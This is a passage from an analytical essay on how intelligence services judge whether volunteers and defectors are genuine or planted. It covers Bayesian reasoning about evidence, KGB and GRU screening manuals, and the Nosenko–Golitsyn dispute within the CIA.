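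Minor material alone will also leave people who start from different estimates far apart. After the minor secret, a colleague who began at 90% moves to 91%, and a sceptic who began at 30% moves to about 33%. The valuable secret would take them to 99% and 87%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, each of two such people expects better evidence to bring the other closer to his own starting view, so both should welcome a better test. The theorem applies to people who agree on what the test results would mean. Officers arguing about a defector often disagree about this, because one thinks the KGB could never release a particular secret and the other thinks it would readily give it up.

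### When the discloser knows how the judge reasons

A discloser who knows which secrets the judge finds convincing will look for one that seems damaging to reveal but isn't. The nerve agent GJ, which the Americans had already rejected as a weapon, suited this purpose well. A Soviet analyst who judged the formula by how secret it looked would have overestimated how much the Americans lost by revealing it.

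The discloser can also adapt. If the KGB learned that the CIA trusted anyone who brought the valuable secret, it could give that secret to dangles as often as genuine sources brought it. The true likelihood ratio would then drop to 1, while the CIA kept using 15. The main limit on this tactic is that the KGB would have to give away valuable secrets. It would lose very little by having dangles bring minor secrets more often.

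Honest sources also adjust what they say to avoid suspicion. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest advice on one policy matches what many racists recommend. If she gives it, the policymaker may suspect her of racism and discount her later advice, so she may lie for his own good. Similarly, a genuine defector who knows of no Soviet penetration of the CIA may hesitate to say so, because a dangle would say the same. If honest sources leave out facts that sound suspicious, their accounts become harder to distinguish from a controlled source's.

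A judge therefore needs evidence whose probability the discloser can't adjust. Intelligence services sometimes create it by marking copies of their own documents, and sometimes they get it by luck. During the Second World War the Germans captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in western Europe, and kept their transmitters working. They sent Moscow accurate and important information. Ettinger and Jehiel infer that the Germans knew Moscow was aware its radios could be captured, and were preserving its trust for a lie at a decisive moment. But Leopold Trepper, the network's leader, only pretended to cooperate after his arrest, and he got a message to Moscow that the Gestapo controlled the transmitters. Moscow would have received accurate reports whether or not the Germans controlled the radios, but the Germans had good reason to stop Trepper's message.

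## Screening a volunteer who may have been sent

An officer meeting a volunteer for the first time has only the visitor, his story and perhaps a few documents, and a hostile service could usually have arranged all of them. The officer may also have very little time before somebody notices that the visitor is missing.

Most volunteers are neither genuine sources nor dangles, so an officer who considers only those two possibilities leaves out fraud and delusion. Serov (1962), then head of the GRU, told its officers in *Work With Walk-ins* that most of the people who regularly turned up at Soviet embassies brought worthless "inventions" or documents. One man sold the Paris embassy typed reports on American units in West Germany that proved to be an exercise for training typists. In 1956 somebody left a luggage locker key at a Soviet mission, and Serov could not tell whether the person was a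 real volunteer or a plant. According to a CIA note to the lecture, the likeliest suspect was a mentally ill former employee of an industrial firm.

### The first meeting

The officer first establishes who the visitor is and what he has access to. Begoum wanted the officer to examine the visitor's papers and learn as much as possible about his service and his position in it. Serov advised asking first what information the visitor could supply, and only gradually about his life and motives, because even a well-disposed volunteer hides personal details to protect himself. If the visitor brought documents, the officer could pretend not to know the language, take them to a colleague and photograph them.

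Serov also told officers to question the visitor closely about his job, since a plant might know only what his briefers had taught him. In Vienna in 1960, a man calling himself Konrad Loezel claimed to have a travel bureau, a friend in a NATO fighter squadron, a seat on a Bavarian defence committee and the formula for a secret military material. When the GRU officers pressed him for details, he became confused. This test catches badly prepared plants, but a dangle who really holds the job he describes will pass it.

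Begoum judged motive by comparing the reasons a man gave with those his story and behaviour suggested. Stated reasons are poor evidence, because agents and handlers both prefer flattering ones. When the CIA reviewed its own double agents in 1960, 55% reportedly served the agency for political reasons, but none reportedly served the Communist side for political reasons. Half were said to enjoy secret work for the CIA and only 27% to enjoy it for the adversary, although a man who likes deception probably likes it whichever side he works for.

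The officer then has to decide whether to go on. Begoum set four questions for a candidate who already works for a hostile service and offers to turn against it:

1. Has he told everything?
2. Can he last? He needs continued access and the nerve to live a double life under growing pressure.
3. Does the adversary trust him? The officer looks at his training, his length of service, the seniority of his case officer and the quality of the communications equipment he has received.
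4. Can the service control his communications in both directions? Begoum thought the adversary's channels were hard to control even in the best circumstances.

The answer to the third question can be ambiguous. A senior case officer and good equipment make a candidate more useful, but a service would also give them to someone it trusted enough to send as a dangle. Begoum did not think one or two bad answers ruled a candidate out, but he wanted unusually strong advantages to offset them.

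One or two sessions usually give the officer enough to arrange a polygraph test, follow up leads and search the files. Begoum wanted this done very quickly because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man". The CIA added some quick checks, starting with tracing any friends or relatives of the volunteer nearby, since a dangle might have orders to contact one with intelligence ties. Officers were also to listen for professional jargon an amateur would not use, and to ask about arrests, because a quick release in a Communist country might mean that the police had recruited him. They could also ask him to sign a statement that if he later appeared in propaganda on the other side, this would be evidence of coercion. The CIA conceded that a man might refuse to sign because he was timid. A quick release may also only mean that the police had no case.

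A source who passes must still face later tests, because his loyalties or circumstances can change. *Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals* (Weiss, 2019) describes "Albert", the son of Russian émigrés, whom the KGB recruited in Turkey in 1939 and later set up in business in Germany. After ten years the KGB decided that he was trustworthy, and its original vetting may have been sound. British intelligence then found out about him and, while he was in hospital, forced him to work for it. His reports became superficial, and he kept asking where a new safe house was. A KGB officer had him followed to meetings with the British and concluded that he had copied parts of his reports from the British press.

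### Old loyalties and hidden channels

Begoum thought an agent was especially dangerous if he hid earlier ties to an intelligence service or a second channel of communication with the adversary. An agent may feel bound to the service that first recruited him long after he claims to have left it. He may also have worked in intelligence longer than his new case officer, who then has little of the authority that better training usually gives.

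A hidden channel lets the adversary exploit the monitoring meant to protect the operation. Suppose an agent of service A confesses to service B, hands over his invisible ink and lets B read every letter he sends home. B now believes it controls his communications. If he has kept a second ink, A can fill the known letters with whatever it wants B to read and send its real instructions in the second ink. The agent can also use it to tell A exactly how much he has confessed.

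The CIA suggested one early check for agents who received orders by radio. Hostile services usually broadcast to such agents at least once a week, so the officer could listen for the next scheduled message. Hearing it would confirm that the agent had described a real channel, but the officer still wouldn't know whether the agent was hiding another one.

A volunteer may also hide things for reasons that have nothing to do with the adversary. In the CIA's cases, willing double agents outnumbered unwilling ones by seven to one, and the willing ones tended to resemble confidence tricksters. They hid things from their wives, creditors and case officers, partly because they enjoyed it. Persistent digging into such a man's past might only make him treat the questioning as a contest, so the CIA recommended letting him reminisce and brag a little. An officer who catches him in a lie has to ask whom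 it serves, because a man may hide a debt or a mistress for his own reasons, but a hidden transmitter requires someone to receive its signals.

### Six methods, and what is left of them in Moscow

In his article on KGB double agents, Orleans lists six traditional methods of asset validation. He also quotes Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, who described the methods a service could rely on in a denied area such as Moscow. Only two methods appear on both lists.

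| Method | Among the six traditional methods | On Redmond's list for denied areas |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the source's reports with other sources | Yes | Yes, if other sources exist |
| Recruit someone inside the hostile service who may know about the source | Yes | Yes |
| Set the source specific tasks and tests | Yes | No |
| Collect intelligence about the source himself | Yes | No |
| Give him a polygraph test | Yes | No |
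| Put him under surveillance | Yes | No |
| Judge the value of what he supplies | No | Yes |
| Study the circumstances of the case, especially how it began | No | Yes |

Meetings in Moscow could not safely last longer than about four to seven minutes, which left no time for a polygraph or a proper interview. A service could send written questions, but it could not watch the source answer them. Following him through a city full of KGB surveillance teams might also have exposed him if he was genuine.

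The two methods that appear only on Redmond's list are weak against a capable adversary, because the service that sends a dangle controls both what he supplies and how the case begins. Corroboration from other sources is better, provided the adversary does not control them too. An agent inside the hostile service could reveal whether the volunteer was sent, but someone has to validate that agent first. Redmond acknowledged that few denied-area cases had other sources to compare.

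Outside denied areas, a service can combine several methods. The Daily Beast's *From Russia's Secret Espionage Archives* summarises a secret 1971 KGB manual on detecting dangles, which describes the case of "Jack", a West German journalist living in Paris. An East German agent asked him to describe four West German trade officials. The Soviets already believed that one of them headed the Paris station of the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and Jack correctly identified him as a spy. Moscow remained suspicious and had Jack look for three West Germans in a Scandinavian country. He returned with accurate details. East German officers in Bonn then discovered that the BND knew about his inquiries and had done nothing to stop them, and the KGB concluded that he was a plant.

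Jack passed the first test by giving up what looked like a serious secret, although the BND may have known that its Paris chief was already compromised. The second test was better because it relied on the BND's behaviour, and Jack could not control what the East Germans found in Bonn. It was still not proof, because a security service that learns of a suspicious inquiry may leave the man alone for a while to see whom he reports to.

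### The signs the KGB looked for

Soviet officers also looked for warning signs. Serov expected a plant to boast about his position and exaggerate his access. According to Orleans, officers in the KGB's foreign intelligence branch distrusted anyone who offered to spy at once and brought a complete plan for staying in touch. The 1971 manual warned against people who promised great secrets at the first meeting, who were careless about their own safety, or whose material soon lost value. The Daily Beast's *Inside the KGB Playbook to Recruit Americans* adds that dangles were said to be eager for payment and the quickest to restore broken contact.

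None of these accounts compares how often dangles and genuine volunteers show these signs, and several sources that the services accepted as genuine showed them:

| Supposed sign of a dangle | A source who showed it |
|---|---|
| Brings a ready-made plan for contact | Adolf Tolkachev, a Moscow radar engineer, gave the Americans sketches of two meeting places and proposed a parked car as a signal |
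| Offers great secrets immediately | Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, brought the KGB in Mexico City what he said was a trove of CIA secrets |
| Tries hard to restore contact | "Mun", who had posted valuable documents to a Soviet embassy, came in person when the GRU dropped him |
| Wants money | "M" sold NATO documents to the GRU one at a time and became a regular agent |
| Is careless about security | "D", a gambler, came to meetings drunk but sold the GRU genuine top secret papers |
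| Soon has little to offer | "N", aged 22, brought a secret missile text and was then posted to another city |

The GRU may have been wrong about some of the people in the last four rows. Even so, the signs fit greedy, frightened or inexperienced volunteers about as well as they fit dangles. The signs also conflict. Officers following the manual were to distrust both people who seemed too eager and people who seemed cautious because they knew they were being examined, but Serov counted caution in a volunteer's favour. When the GRU tested one man, "X", by asking him to bring more papers to the same embassy house, he refused to take the risk again, and the officers thought better of him for it. A competent service could teach a dangle to refuse too.

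The manual describes two typists with almost identical profiles, and in both cases the useful evidence came from outside the woman's own account. "Gretta" and "Liviya" were single, in their mid-twenties, employed in embassies and supposedly left-wing, and each had become interested in a married man. Gretta pursued a Hungarian intelligence officer in London and hinted at the documents she handled. The KGB put her under surveillance and saw her meet a BND official. The Bulgarians approached Liviya through a doctor whose wife had been at school with her. The doctor confirmed that her views were sincere and that a colleague had left her with a child and little money, and she later became a productive agent.

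Even outside evidence can have two explanations. When an Italian telephoned a Soviet embassy and proposed a meeting in Rome, the GRU did not attend but watched the place and saw counterintelligence officers all around it. Serov treated this as a trap. But when Soviet officers went to open the locker in the 1956 case, they also found counterintelligence cars nearby, and Serov blamed a tapped telephone. If the Rome call was tapped too, a genuine volunteer would have drawn the same surveillance. The officers' presence would have been better evidence of a trap if the Italian had arranged the meeting in a way the police could not overhear.

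### Turning away the genuine volunteer

Refusing everybody is the easiest way to avoid dangles. Serov complained that until about 1960, GRU officers abroad had generally assumed that all offers were provocations. They turned people away and told Moscow afterwards, when nobody could correct the mistake. Officers risked a public scandal if they accepted a plant, but would probably never find out what they had lost by refusing a genuine source.

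In May 1959 two men offered the Soviet military attaché in Stockholm information about a naval base. He asked them to leave and reported them to the Swedish defence ministry, and in March 1960 the newspapers announced their arrest for spying. At their trial they said they had only meant to cheat the Soviets out of 2,000 kroner. That may have been true, but it was also their best defence. Serov worried more that other potential volunteers had read about the case. A service known for betraying volunteers will receive fewer genuine ones, and dangles may make up a larger share of those who still come.

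The KGB made a worse mistake in 1973, when its chief in Mexico City took Agee for an obvious plant and sent him away. Agee went to the Cubans, who shared his information with Moscow. Oleg Kalugin, then head of counterintelligence for the KGB's foreign branch, said he cursed his officers as he read the material. According to The Daily Beast, it included the names of 250 covert operatives in the Americas.

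Tolkachev had to be more persistent. He first gave a note to an American in Moscow in January 1977, and by May he had approached the CIA's station chief four times without getting an answer. The KGB often ran dangles against the Americans in Moscow, and his early notes gave the CIA little to judge him by. Washington also wanted to avoid a spy scandal while the new Carter administration was opening talks with the Soviets. Later that year, after the CIA had lost agents in Moscow and the KGB had caught one of its officers there, the agency's director suspended operations in the city. Tolkachev tried again in December with a letter containing technical details of Soviet aircraft. He identified himself fully early in 1978, and the CIA accepted him that year.

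He went on to photograph thousands of pages about Soviet radars, missiles and fighter aircraft, which American officials valued at billions of dollars in saved research. The CIA could have judged him sooner by giving him a safe way to send a technical sample. His early notes were vague because he feared they might reach the wrong hands, and their vagueness made the CIA reluctant to provide a safer channel.

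Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, had a similar experience. In August 1960 he gave two American students in Moscow a letter for their embassy, and when the CIA failed to make contact, he approached British and Canadian visitors. British and American officers finally met him in London in April 1961. He supplied Soviet missile manuals that helped American analysts during the Cuban missile crisis. Serov, who had been teaching GRU officers to give volunteers a proper hearing, lost his post when the Soviets discovered Penkovsky.

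Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, looked for such mistakes systematically. In July 1971 he completed a study of sources and volunteers whom James Angleton, the agency's counterintelligence chief, had condemned as Soviet provocations. He found that most had probably been genuine, and Orleans considers him correct. The study encouraged the CIA to deal with Soviet volunteers again, but it also helped establish an informal rule that the KGB never dangled its own staff officers. Because Gerber had examined people the CIA distrusted, his results were good evidence that it rejected too many genuine sources, but they could not show how many dangles it had accepted.

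### Letting in the one who was sent

Redmond thought the CIA overcorrected in the years after Angleton left. He wrote that officers often refused to believe that the adversary controlled their sources, particularly when promotions depended on the cases.

The KGB manual's example of a sent agent is "Guber", a German lieutenant who surrendered to the Red Army in 1943. In a prison camp he exposed two underground fascist groups, and in 1950 Soviet intelligence began to train him as a spy for West Germany. While preparing his cover story, officers checked his past. A neighbour remembered the Munich dentist whom Guber called his father, but said the man had no children. The British had removed the archive of the university where Guber claimed to have studied medicine, but the Soviets found a former accountant who had kept his own list of students receiving ration cards, and Guber was not on it.

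The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed* reports that Guber then confessed that the British had captured him in Africa, trained him and sent him to the Soviet front. A confession made in Soviet custody is not strong evidence, and the absence of his name from the ration list proves only that he lied about his studies. But the list was a good test because the British probably did not know it existed. The Soviets could have looked for something like it before they spent money training him.

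Jordanian intelligence arrested Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor who wrote for jihadist websites, in January 2009. Believing it had recruited him, it sent him to Pakistan. In the CIA's 1960 terms, he was a detected and doubled agent rather than an ordinary volunteer. The agency had called such agents "frequently perilous and unprofitable" because they rarely changed sides sincerely. He sent back a video of himself with a senior al-Qaeda figure, then reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, whom the CIA badly wanted to find.

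On 30 December 2009 al-Balawi came to a CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan. No CIA officer had met him before. The guards let his car through without searching him, a group of officers came out to greet him, and he detonated a bomb under his clothes. He killed seven CIA personnel, a Jordanian intelligence officer and an Afghan driver. Weeks earlier another Jordanian officer had warned the CIA in Amman that al-Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda, but the warning did not reach the people planning the meeting. In October 2010 Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, announced that an internal review had found the agency had not fully vetted al-Balawi or taken adequate security precautions. The review attributed the lapses to failures of communication and management across several parts of the CIA, not to any one person.

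The video was strong evidence that al-Balawi had reached al-Qaeda's leaders but weak evidence of his loyalty, because a man those leaders had sent could obtain it more easily than a spy could.

The CIA could also have kept working with al-Balawi without letting him into the base unsearched. Suppose reading a source's messages brings a gain of 4 if he is genuine and a loss of 1 if he is not. An officer should read them whenever he thinks the source is more than 20% likely to be genuine. If an unsearched meeting brings the same gain but risks a loss of 400, the officer should be more than 99% sure the source is genuine before agreeing to it. A search at the gate would have made the meeting much safer without requiring anyone to decide whose side al-Balawi was on.

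## The Nosenko dispute and five ways of judging a source

Yuri Nosenko was a KGB officer who worked against Americans in Moscow. In June 1962 he went to Geneva as security officer to a Soviet disarmament delegation and offered information to the CIA. He said he needed about $250 to replace money he had lost. One of his first leads pointed to a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, and a CIA cable reported that he had "conclusively proved his bona fides". He went home, returned to Geneva in January 1964 and defected. He now claimed to have handled the KGB's dealings with Lee Harvey Oswald in 1959, and said the KGB had neither recruited Oswald nor taken part in President Kennedy's murder two months earlier.

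The CIA then imprisoned Nosenko. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes what happened, using the agency's internal files. The operator who gave Nosenko his first polygraph test, in April 1964, said he knew beforehand that Nosenko was supposed to be a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The CIA held and interrogated Nosenko for more than three years, over two of them in almost total isolation. Its Office of Security took charge of him in October 1967. A year later Bruce Solie, an officer there, concluded that Nosenko had held the posts he claimed and that the KGB had not sent him. The FBI had come to a similar view a month earlier. Nosenko later lectured for the CIA, but some of the officers who had doubted him never changed their minds.

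### Why true leads looked like bait

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in Helsinki in December 1961, supplied much of the case against Nosenko. At first he knew of only one KGB agent in the CIA, code-named "Sasha", who had worked in Germany. By October 1964 he was telling the agency's director that there might be 30. He also said the KGB had sent Nosenko to distract the CIA from Golitsyn's leads.

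James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, was ready to believe him. Angleton had served in London during the war and knew how the British had run captured German agents. He had studied the Trust, a supposed anti-Bolshevik movement of the 1920s that Soviet intelligence controlled, and a Polish resistance group that the Communists had used in the same way from 1948 to 1952. Kim Philby, a British officer he often met in Washington, turned out to be a Soviet spy. Angleton concluded that the KGB was deceiving the CIA on the same scale. The British had read German messages to check that the Germans believed the captured agents, and he assumed that the KGB used moles inside the CIA to make the same check.

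Several CIA officers believed the Soviets had given away real operations before, according to *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal CIA study led by John Hart. They thought the Soviets had let Heinz Felfe, their agent in West German intelligence, expose many Soviet operations in Germany to build up his reputation. Hart thought there was some substance to this. David Murphy and Tennent Bagley, the two officers in the CIA's Soviet division with the most influence over Nosenko's case, had spent most of their careers in the division that dealt with Eastern Europe, where the Felfe case had made a deep impression.

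Angleton and Golitsyn reasoned that a mole would have told the KGB about Nosenko's first contact in 1962. The KGB would then have let him travel again only if it controlled him, so it must have chosen everything he brought in 1964. On this reasoning, a true lead showed only what the KGB was willing to give up. The argument depended on the mole's existence. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, considers it reasonable for Angleton to have presumed that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA, since they had penetrated other services. But Angleton had no source except Golitsyn to guide his search.

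### Motive, anomalies and the litmus test

In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), Richards Heuer sorted the arguments by method and judged Nosenko genuine. Heuer had a personal stake in the dispute. *Remembering Richards J. Heuer* (2018), a tribute in the CIA's journal, records that in 1975 he feared his position on the case would block his promotion in operations.

Judging a source by **motive** means asking what the KGB stood to gain by sending Nosenko. His accusers said that in 1962 it wanted to protect its moles and in 1964 it wanted to clear itself of Kennedy's murder. The second motive can't explain the first contact, which came 17 months before the murder. His denial about Oswald is weak evidence either way, because a genuine defector who knew the KGB was innocent would have said the same. An imaginative analyst can find a motive for almost any deception, but finding one doesn't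 show that the deception took place. Analysts can also misjudge the source's motives. Angleton thought it incredible that a KGB officer would give up valuable secrets because he had got drunk and needed $300, yet the GRU had bought top secret papers from a gambler who came to meetings drunk.

The **anomalies and inconsistencies** approach tests whether the source's story is consistent and fits the other evidence. Nosenko's story often failed this test. He lied about his rank, and he later admitted inventing the telegram from Moscow that had supposedly forced him to defect at once. His interrogators took such lies as proof that he was working from a cover story. But some of his supposed lies were poor translations, and Angleton's staff had no Russian linguist who could work on the case. Reviewers who studied the polygraph charts years later found no sign of deception on several key questions,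 although his interrogators had accused him of lying in every answer.

Inconsistencies in a defector's story mean little until an analyst knows how many to expect from a genuine defector. Genuine defectors exaggerate their importance and hide embarrassing episodes, and years of hostile questioning will produce more contradictions. The subject of a lie also matters. A defector could lie about his rank out of vanity, but a false account of how the KGB caught a CIA agent might protect whoever betrayed the agent.

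The **litmus test** compares a source's information with that of a source the service already trusts. Angleton used Golitsyn as his standard, and Nosenko failed. But Golitsyn was a poor standard. The CIA diagnosed him as a "paranoid personality" early in 1962 but treated this as a threat to his cooperation rather than a reason to question his theories. That summer or later, officers showed him a list of names, and he identified Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had changed his surname from Klibanski, as "Sasha". The FBI found that Karlow was not "Sasha", but he still lost his job. Further details from Golitsyn led to the right man, Igor Orlov, only in 1964. Golitsyn also reportedly said in August 1962 that the split between China and the Soviet Union was real, then changed his account after a debriefer speculated that it might be a deception.

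Other Soviet sources vouched for Nosenko, so using one of them as the standard would have given the opposite result. Any error in the trusted source's information affects the judgment of everyone compared with him.

### What Nosenko's leads cost the KGB

The **cost accounting** approach asks whether the KGB would have given up so much to make a plant believable. A lead that was worthless to the KGB is weak evidence, even if the CIA found it valuable. The main items need separate answers:

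| What Nosenko supplied | Had the KGB already lost the secret? |
|---|---|
| Information leading to William Vassall, the spy in the Admiralty | Partly. Golitsyn had already warned of a naval spy, but Vassall kept working until his arrest in September 1962 |
| Details of the microphones in the American embassy in Moscow | Partly. Golitsyn had described them too vaguely for anyone to find them |
| A lead to Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant who had let the KGB copy documents from a military vault near Paris | Largely. Johnson had left the vault in 1963 |
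| Confirmation that Alexandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer, had given the Americans genuine papers in 1963 | Perhaps not. The embassy returned the papers, but the CIA's station chief had photographed them first |
| Two Soviet officials abroad whom the CIA might recruit | No, if the suggestions were honest |
| Information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 agents or contacts | Unclear. The totals do not show how many were new to the CIA or still active |

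Someone who thinks the KGB sent Nosenko can argue that it had written off Vassall and the microphones when Golitsyn defected. The argument has some force, because the KGB would have acted on what it thought it had lost, even if it was wrong. If, to use invented figures, the KGB thought the British had an 80% chance of catching Vassall within a year without further help, then by exposing him it would give up only a fifth of the value he would have had after that year if he stayed free, plus whatever he could have supplied before his arrest.

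The microphones are better evidence for Nosenko. American officials failed to find them for two years after Golitsyn's warning, and found them only after Nosenko described the system in detail. If the KGB had informants in the CIA, as Angleton believed, it should have known that Golitsyn's description had not been enough. Angleton's own theory therefore makes this disclosure a greater sacrifice for the KGB.

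Judging a source by the value of what he discloses can mislead in either direction. A source may look unproductive because the analyst is looking at the wrong material. A March 1964 memorandum called Nosenko's "positive intelligence", or information about things other than spying, "practically nil" and said this alone cast doubt on him. An internal CIA rebuttal called these claims incorrect and said nobody had consulted the three officers in the agency's clandestine service with the experience to judge. An officer who had spent his career watching Americans in Moscow would in any case know more about KGB operations than about Soviet military plans.

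The analyst may also assume that the KGB was protecting a secret worth any sacrifice. If a supposed mole in the CIA has unlimited value, even a disclosure that badly damaged the KGB can't count in Nosenko's favour. Judging a source by the damage its disclosures did therefore requires a rough limit on what the protected secret could be worth. The table's first two items and the unknown number of active agents among the 300 suggest that Nosenko did the KGB more harm than an ordinary dangle would have, but they don't rule out an exceptional operation.

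### The predictive test

The **predictive test** compares what a theory predicts with what later happens. Angleton's theory predicted that investigators would find moles in the CIA. In November 1964, the CIA and FBI began a joint inquiry called HONETOL, a name that combined FBI director Hoover's surname with Golitsyn's first name, Anatoliy. It focused on five people Golitsyn had named, and officers reportedly reviewed the files of "scores" more. The FBI withdrew after about three months. Of the five, it accepted only Orlov as a Soviet agent, and he no longer worked for the CIA.

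Other predictions failed. Angleton believed that the KGB had staged the delivery of Cherepanov's papers, but an exhaustive CIA review later found that Cherepanov was a genuine volunteer. Angleton also thought that Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who gave information to American intelligence for many years, was under Soviet control, but the Soviets eventually executed him.

This evidence counts against the theory, but investigators can miss a competent mole. A believer can also revise the theory after each failure. Bagley said a former KGB general had told him that Polyakov started as a plant and began spying in earnest in 1965. That could be true, but it also reconciles the theory with Polyakov's execution, which had seemed to contradict it. A fair test requires the analyst to write down in advance what result he expects, by what date, and what he will conclude if it doesn't come.

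### Bagley's case and the replies

Bagley met Nosenko in Geneva in 1962 and later led his interrogation. In *Spy Wars* (2007), he argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko in 1962 to conceal agents who had been inside American intelligence since at least the late 1950s. On this account, Nosenko's return after Kennedy's murder was a risky change of plan. According to a reader's review, *Spy Wars by Tennent H. Bagley* (2008), two of Bagley's strongest points are that Nosenko could not have read the KGB files he claimed to have reviewed, and that his stories of how the KGB had discovered two CIA agents in Moscow were probably false.

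The second point would explain what the KGB gained. *Tennent H. Bagley*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says Bagley was certain that undiscovered moles had betrayed Pyotr Popov, a GRU officer who spied for the CIA, in early 1957, and that the KGB learned about Oleg Penkovsky within two weeks of his recruitment. If so, a defector who credited Soviet surveillance with catching such agents would have protected the people who betrayed them.

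Bagley's argument persuaded some well-informed readers. In *A Ghost of the Cold War*, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that nobody could read the book without developing doubts about Nosenko. Volodarsky and Gordievsky called Bagley the greatest expert on the case, and Gordievsky had himself been a KGB officer working for the British. The Cipher Brief's *The Spy Who Knew Too Much* also holds that serious questions remain. Bagley denied the common charge that he had first trusted Nosenko and then fallen under Angleton's influence. His critics have their own interests too, since the CIA had imprisoned Nosenko for years and so had good reason to want the dispute closed.

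Nosenko's defenders reply that the CIA's Office of Security and the FBI each investigated him in 1968 and cleared him. Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, had defended him in a 31-page paper in 1965, contrasting his detailed leads with Golitsyn's vague ones. Nosenko also never confessed to being a plant during more than three years of confinement, although a determined plant might not have confessed either. Robarge notes that critics object to Bagley's reliance on unnamed former KGB officers for essential points, because other historians can't check whether those men knew what they claimed to know.

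Bagley also set Nosenko's defenders 20 questions and claimed that a single "no" would discredit him. But a "no" might show only that Nosenko had lied about what he had read or done. To show that the KGB sent him, Bagley needed evidence that a vain or frightened defector would have been much less likely than a KGB agent to tell the same lies.

The Washington Times (2007) advised outsiders who had not read the thousands of pages in the files not to take sides. Still, on the published evidence, Nosenko was more likely a genuine defector who lied about himself. Bagley's explanation requires moles whom nobody has identified, while the alternative requires only an unreliable man with real access. A KGB record of Nosenko's instructions, or proof of who betrayed Popov, could reverse that judgment.

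### When no evidence can clear a source

The two officials Nosenko suggested recruiting were old friends of his, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev at UNESCO in Paris. Both drank too much, and the CIA had reliable independent evidence that they might be open to recruitment. Hart's CIA study quotes a July 1964 memorandum in which the Soviet division treated this evidence as a warning. The division wrote that other sources had mentioned Suslov, "supporting our suspicion that he is being offered to us". A Soviet official who was already a CIA agent had mentioned Vakhrushev, and the division suggested that this agent might have been testing the Americans' interest.

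Confirmation from a second source now made both sources look more suspect. By the same logic, any Soviet intelligence officer who vouched for Nosenko was another plant, and Golitsyn, the only KGB defector who condemned him, was the only one telling the truth. In January 1969 Angleton still refused to accept that Nosenko was genuine, because that would have meant repudiating Golitsyn.

An officer cannot consistently count a lead as evidence that a source is a plant both if it proves true, as bait, and if it proves false, as a lie. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that Nosenko is a plant and is about to check one of his leads. If finding the lead true would raise that estimate to 60%, finding it false must lower it below 50%, because his present estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. If both results would raise his estimate,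 it should already be higher.

The officer can avoid the trap by deciding in advance what would count in Nosenko's favour. In 1964 the CIA could have listed every active KGB agent Nosenko exposed whom Golitsyn could not have known about, then decided how many such agents the KGB would plausibly sacrifice. Officers would have disagreed about the number, but Nosenko would at least have had a test he could pass.

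Hart also criticised the division for treating each source as either wholly trustworthy or a threat to national security. Begoum's advice to "mirror-read" a case, or look at it from the hostile service's side, had become a doctrine, but Hart could not find it defined anywhere in thousands of pages. Bagley did suggest a middle course in November 1964. He told Richard Helms, then head of clandestine operations, that the CIA could approach Vakhrushev, take what the KGB was willing to sacrifice and sort the good from the bad. Helms replied that doing this with Nosenko had already taken months.

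Suspicion eventually fell on people who shared it. Murphy had come to accept Angleton's theory while head of the Soviet division, yet he was one of the five suspects Golitsyn named. Clare Petty, a former member of Angleton's staff, came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB asset.

### What the suspicion cost, and the overcorrection

Officers lost their careers over accusations that nobody could support. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and the family of Richard Kovich, another officer on Golitsyn's list. *Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s* reports that the dispute also cast doubt on other Soviet defectors and agents and led the FBI to question its own sources.

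The lost intelligence is harder to measure. In October 1968 the CIA's Inspector General criticised the Soviet division for "excessive pessimism" and blamed the division's problems on its preoccupation with Nosenko. Royden reports that veterans described operations against the Soviet Union as paralysed, though that is too strong for the whole period, since the CIA ran Polyakov abroad for years while Angleton insisted that he was controlled. But Hart found that almost all the agency's best Soviet and East European sources between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so routinely distrusting volunteers threatened its main supply of good sources. He concluded that nobody knew how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have gained.

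Tom Mangold, a BBC journalist, wrote a critical biography of Angleton. According to the Bangor Daily News review of the book, Angleton claimed to have turned back at least 22 Soviets as double agents, and Mangold reported that the CIA and FBI had since established that all of them were genuine. Agencies can rarely prove that a rejected volunteer was genuine, so this figure is less certain than it sounds. Outsiders cannot read the fullest internal history. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) says that Cleveland Cram, a CIA officer, spent six years writing its 12 volumes, which the agency had not released.

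Angleton left at the end of 1974, and opposition to his views quickly became orthodoxy at the CIA. An officer who doubted a KGB volunteer now risked sounding like Angleton. Gerber's 1971 review had helped establish an informal rule that the KGB never dangled its own staff officers. The rule repeated Angleton's error in the opposite direction, because it settled whether a volunteer was genuine before anyone had examined him.

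## Testing a source with marked information and independent evidence

Much of the evidence in the Nosenko dispute came from people whom one side or the other already distrusted. A service can rely less on such people by planting a piece of information and seeing where it turns up. It can also look for evidence that neither the source nor his controller could have shaped.

### Planting one item

In the simplest test, a service gives a suspect information that nobody else outside the service has, then watches for signs that the adversary has received it. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, called this a "barium meal" in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), after the barium a patient swallows so that a doctor can follow its path on an X-ray.

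Suppose that service B reads every letter the invented signals officer sends home, and wants to know whether he also has a hidden channel to service A. One of B's officers tells him, as if by accident, that a courier will leave money in a particular station locker on Friday. B checks that none of the signals officer's letters mentions the locker, and watches the locker from a distance. If a surveillance team from A turns up, he probably has a hidden channel.

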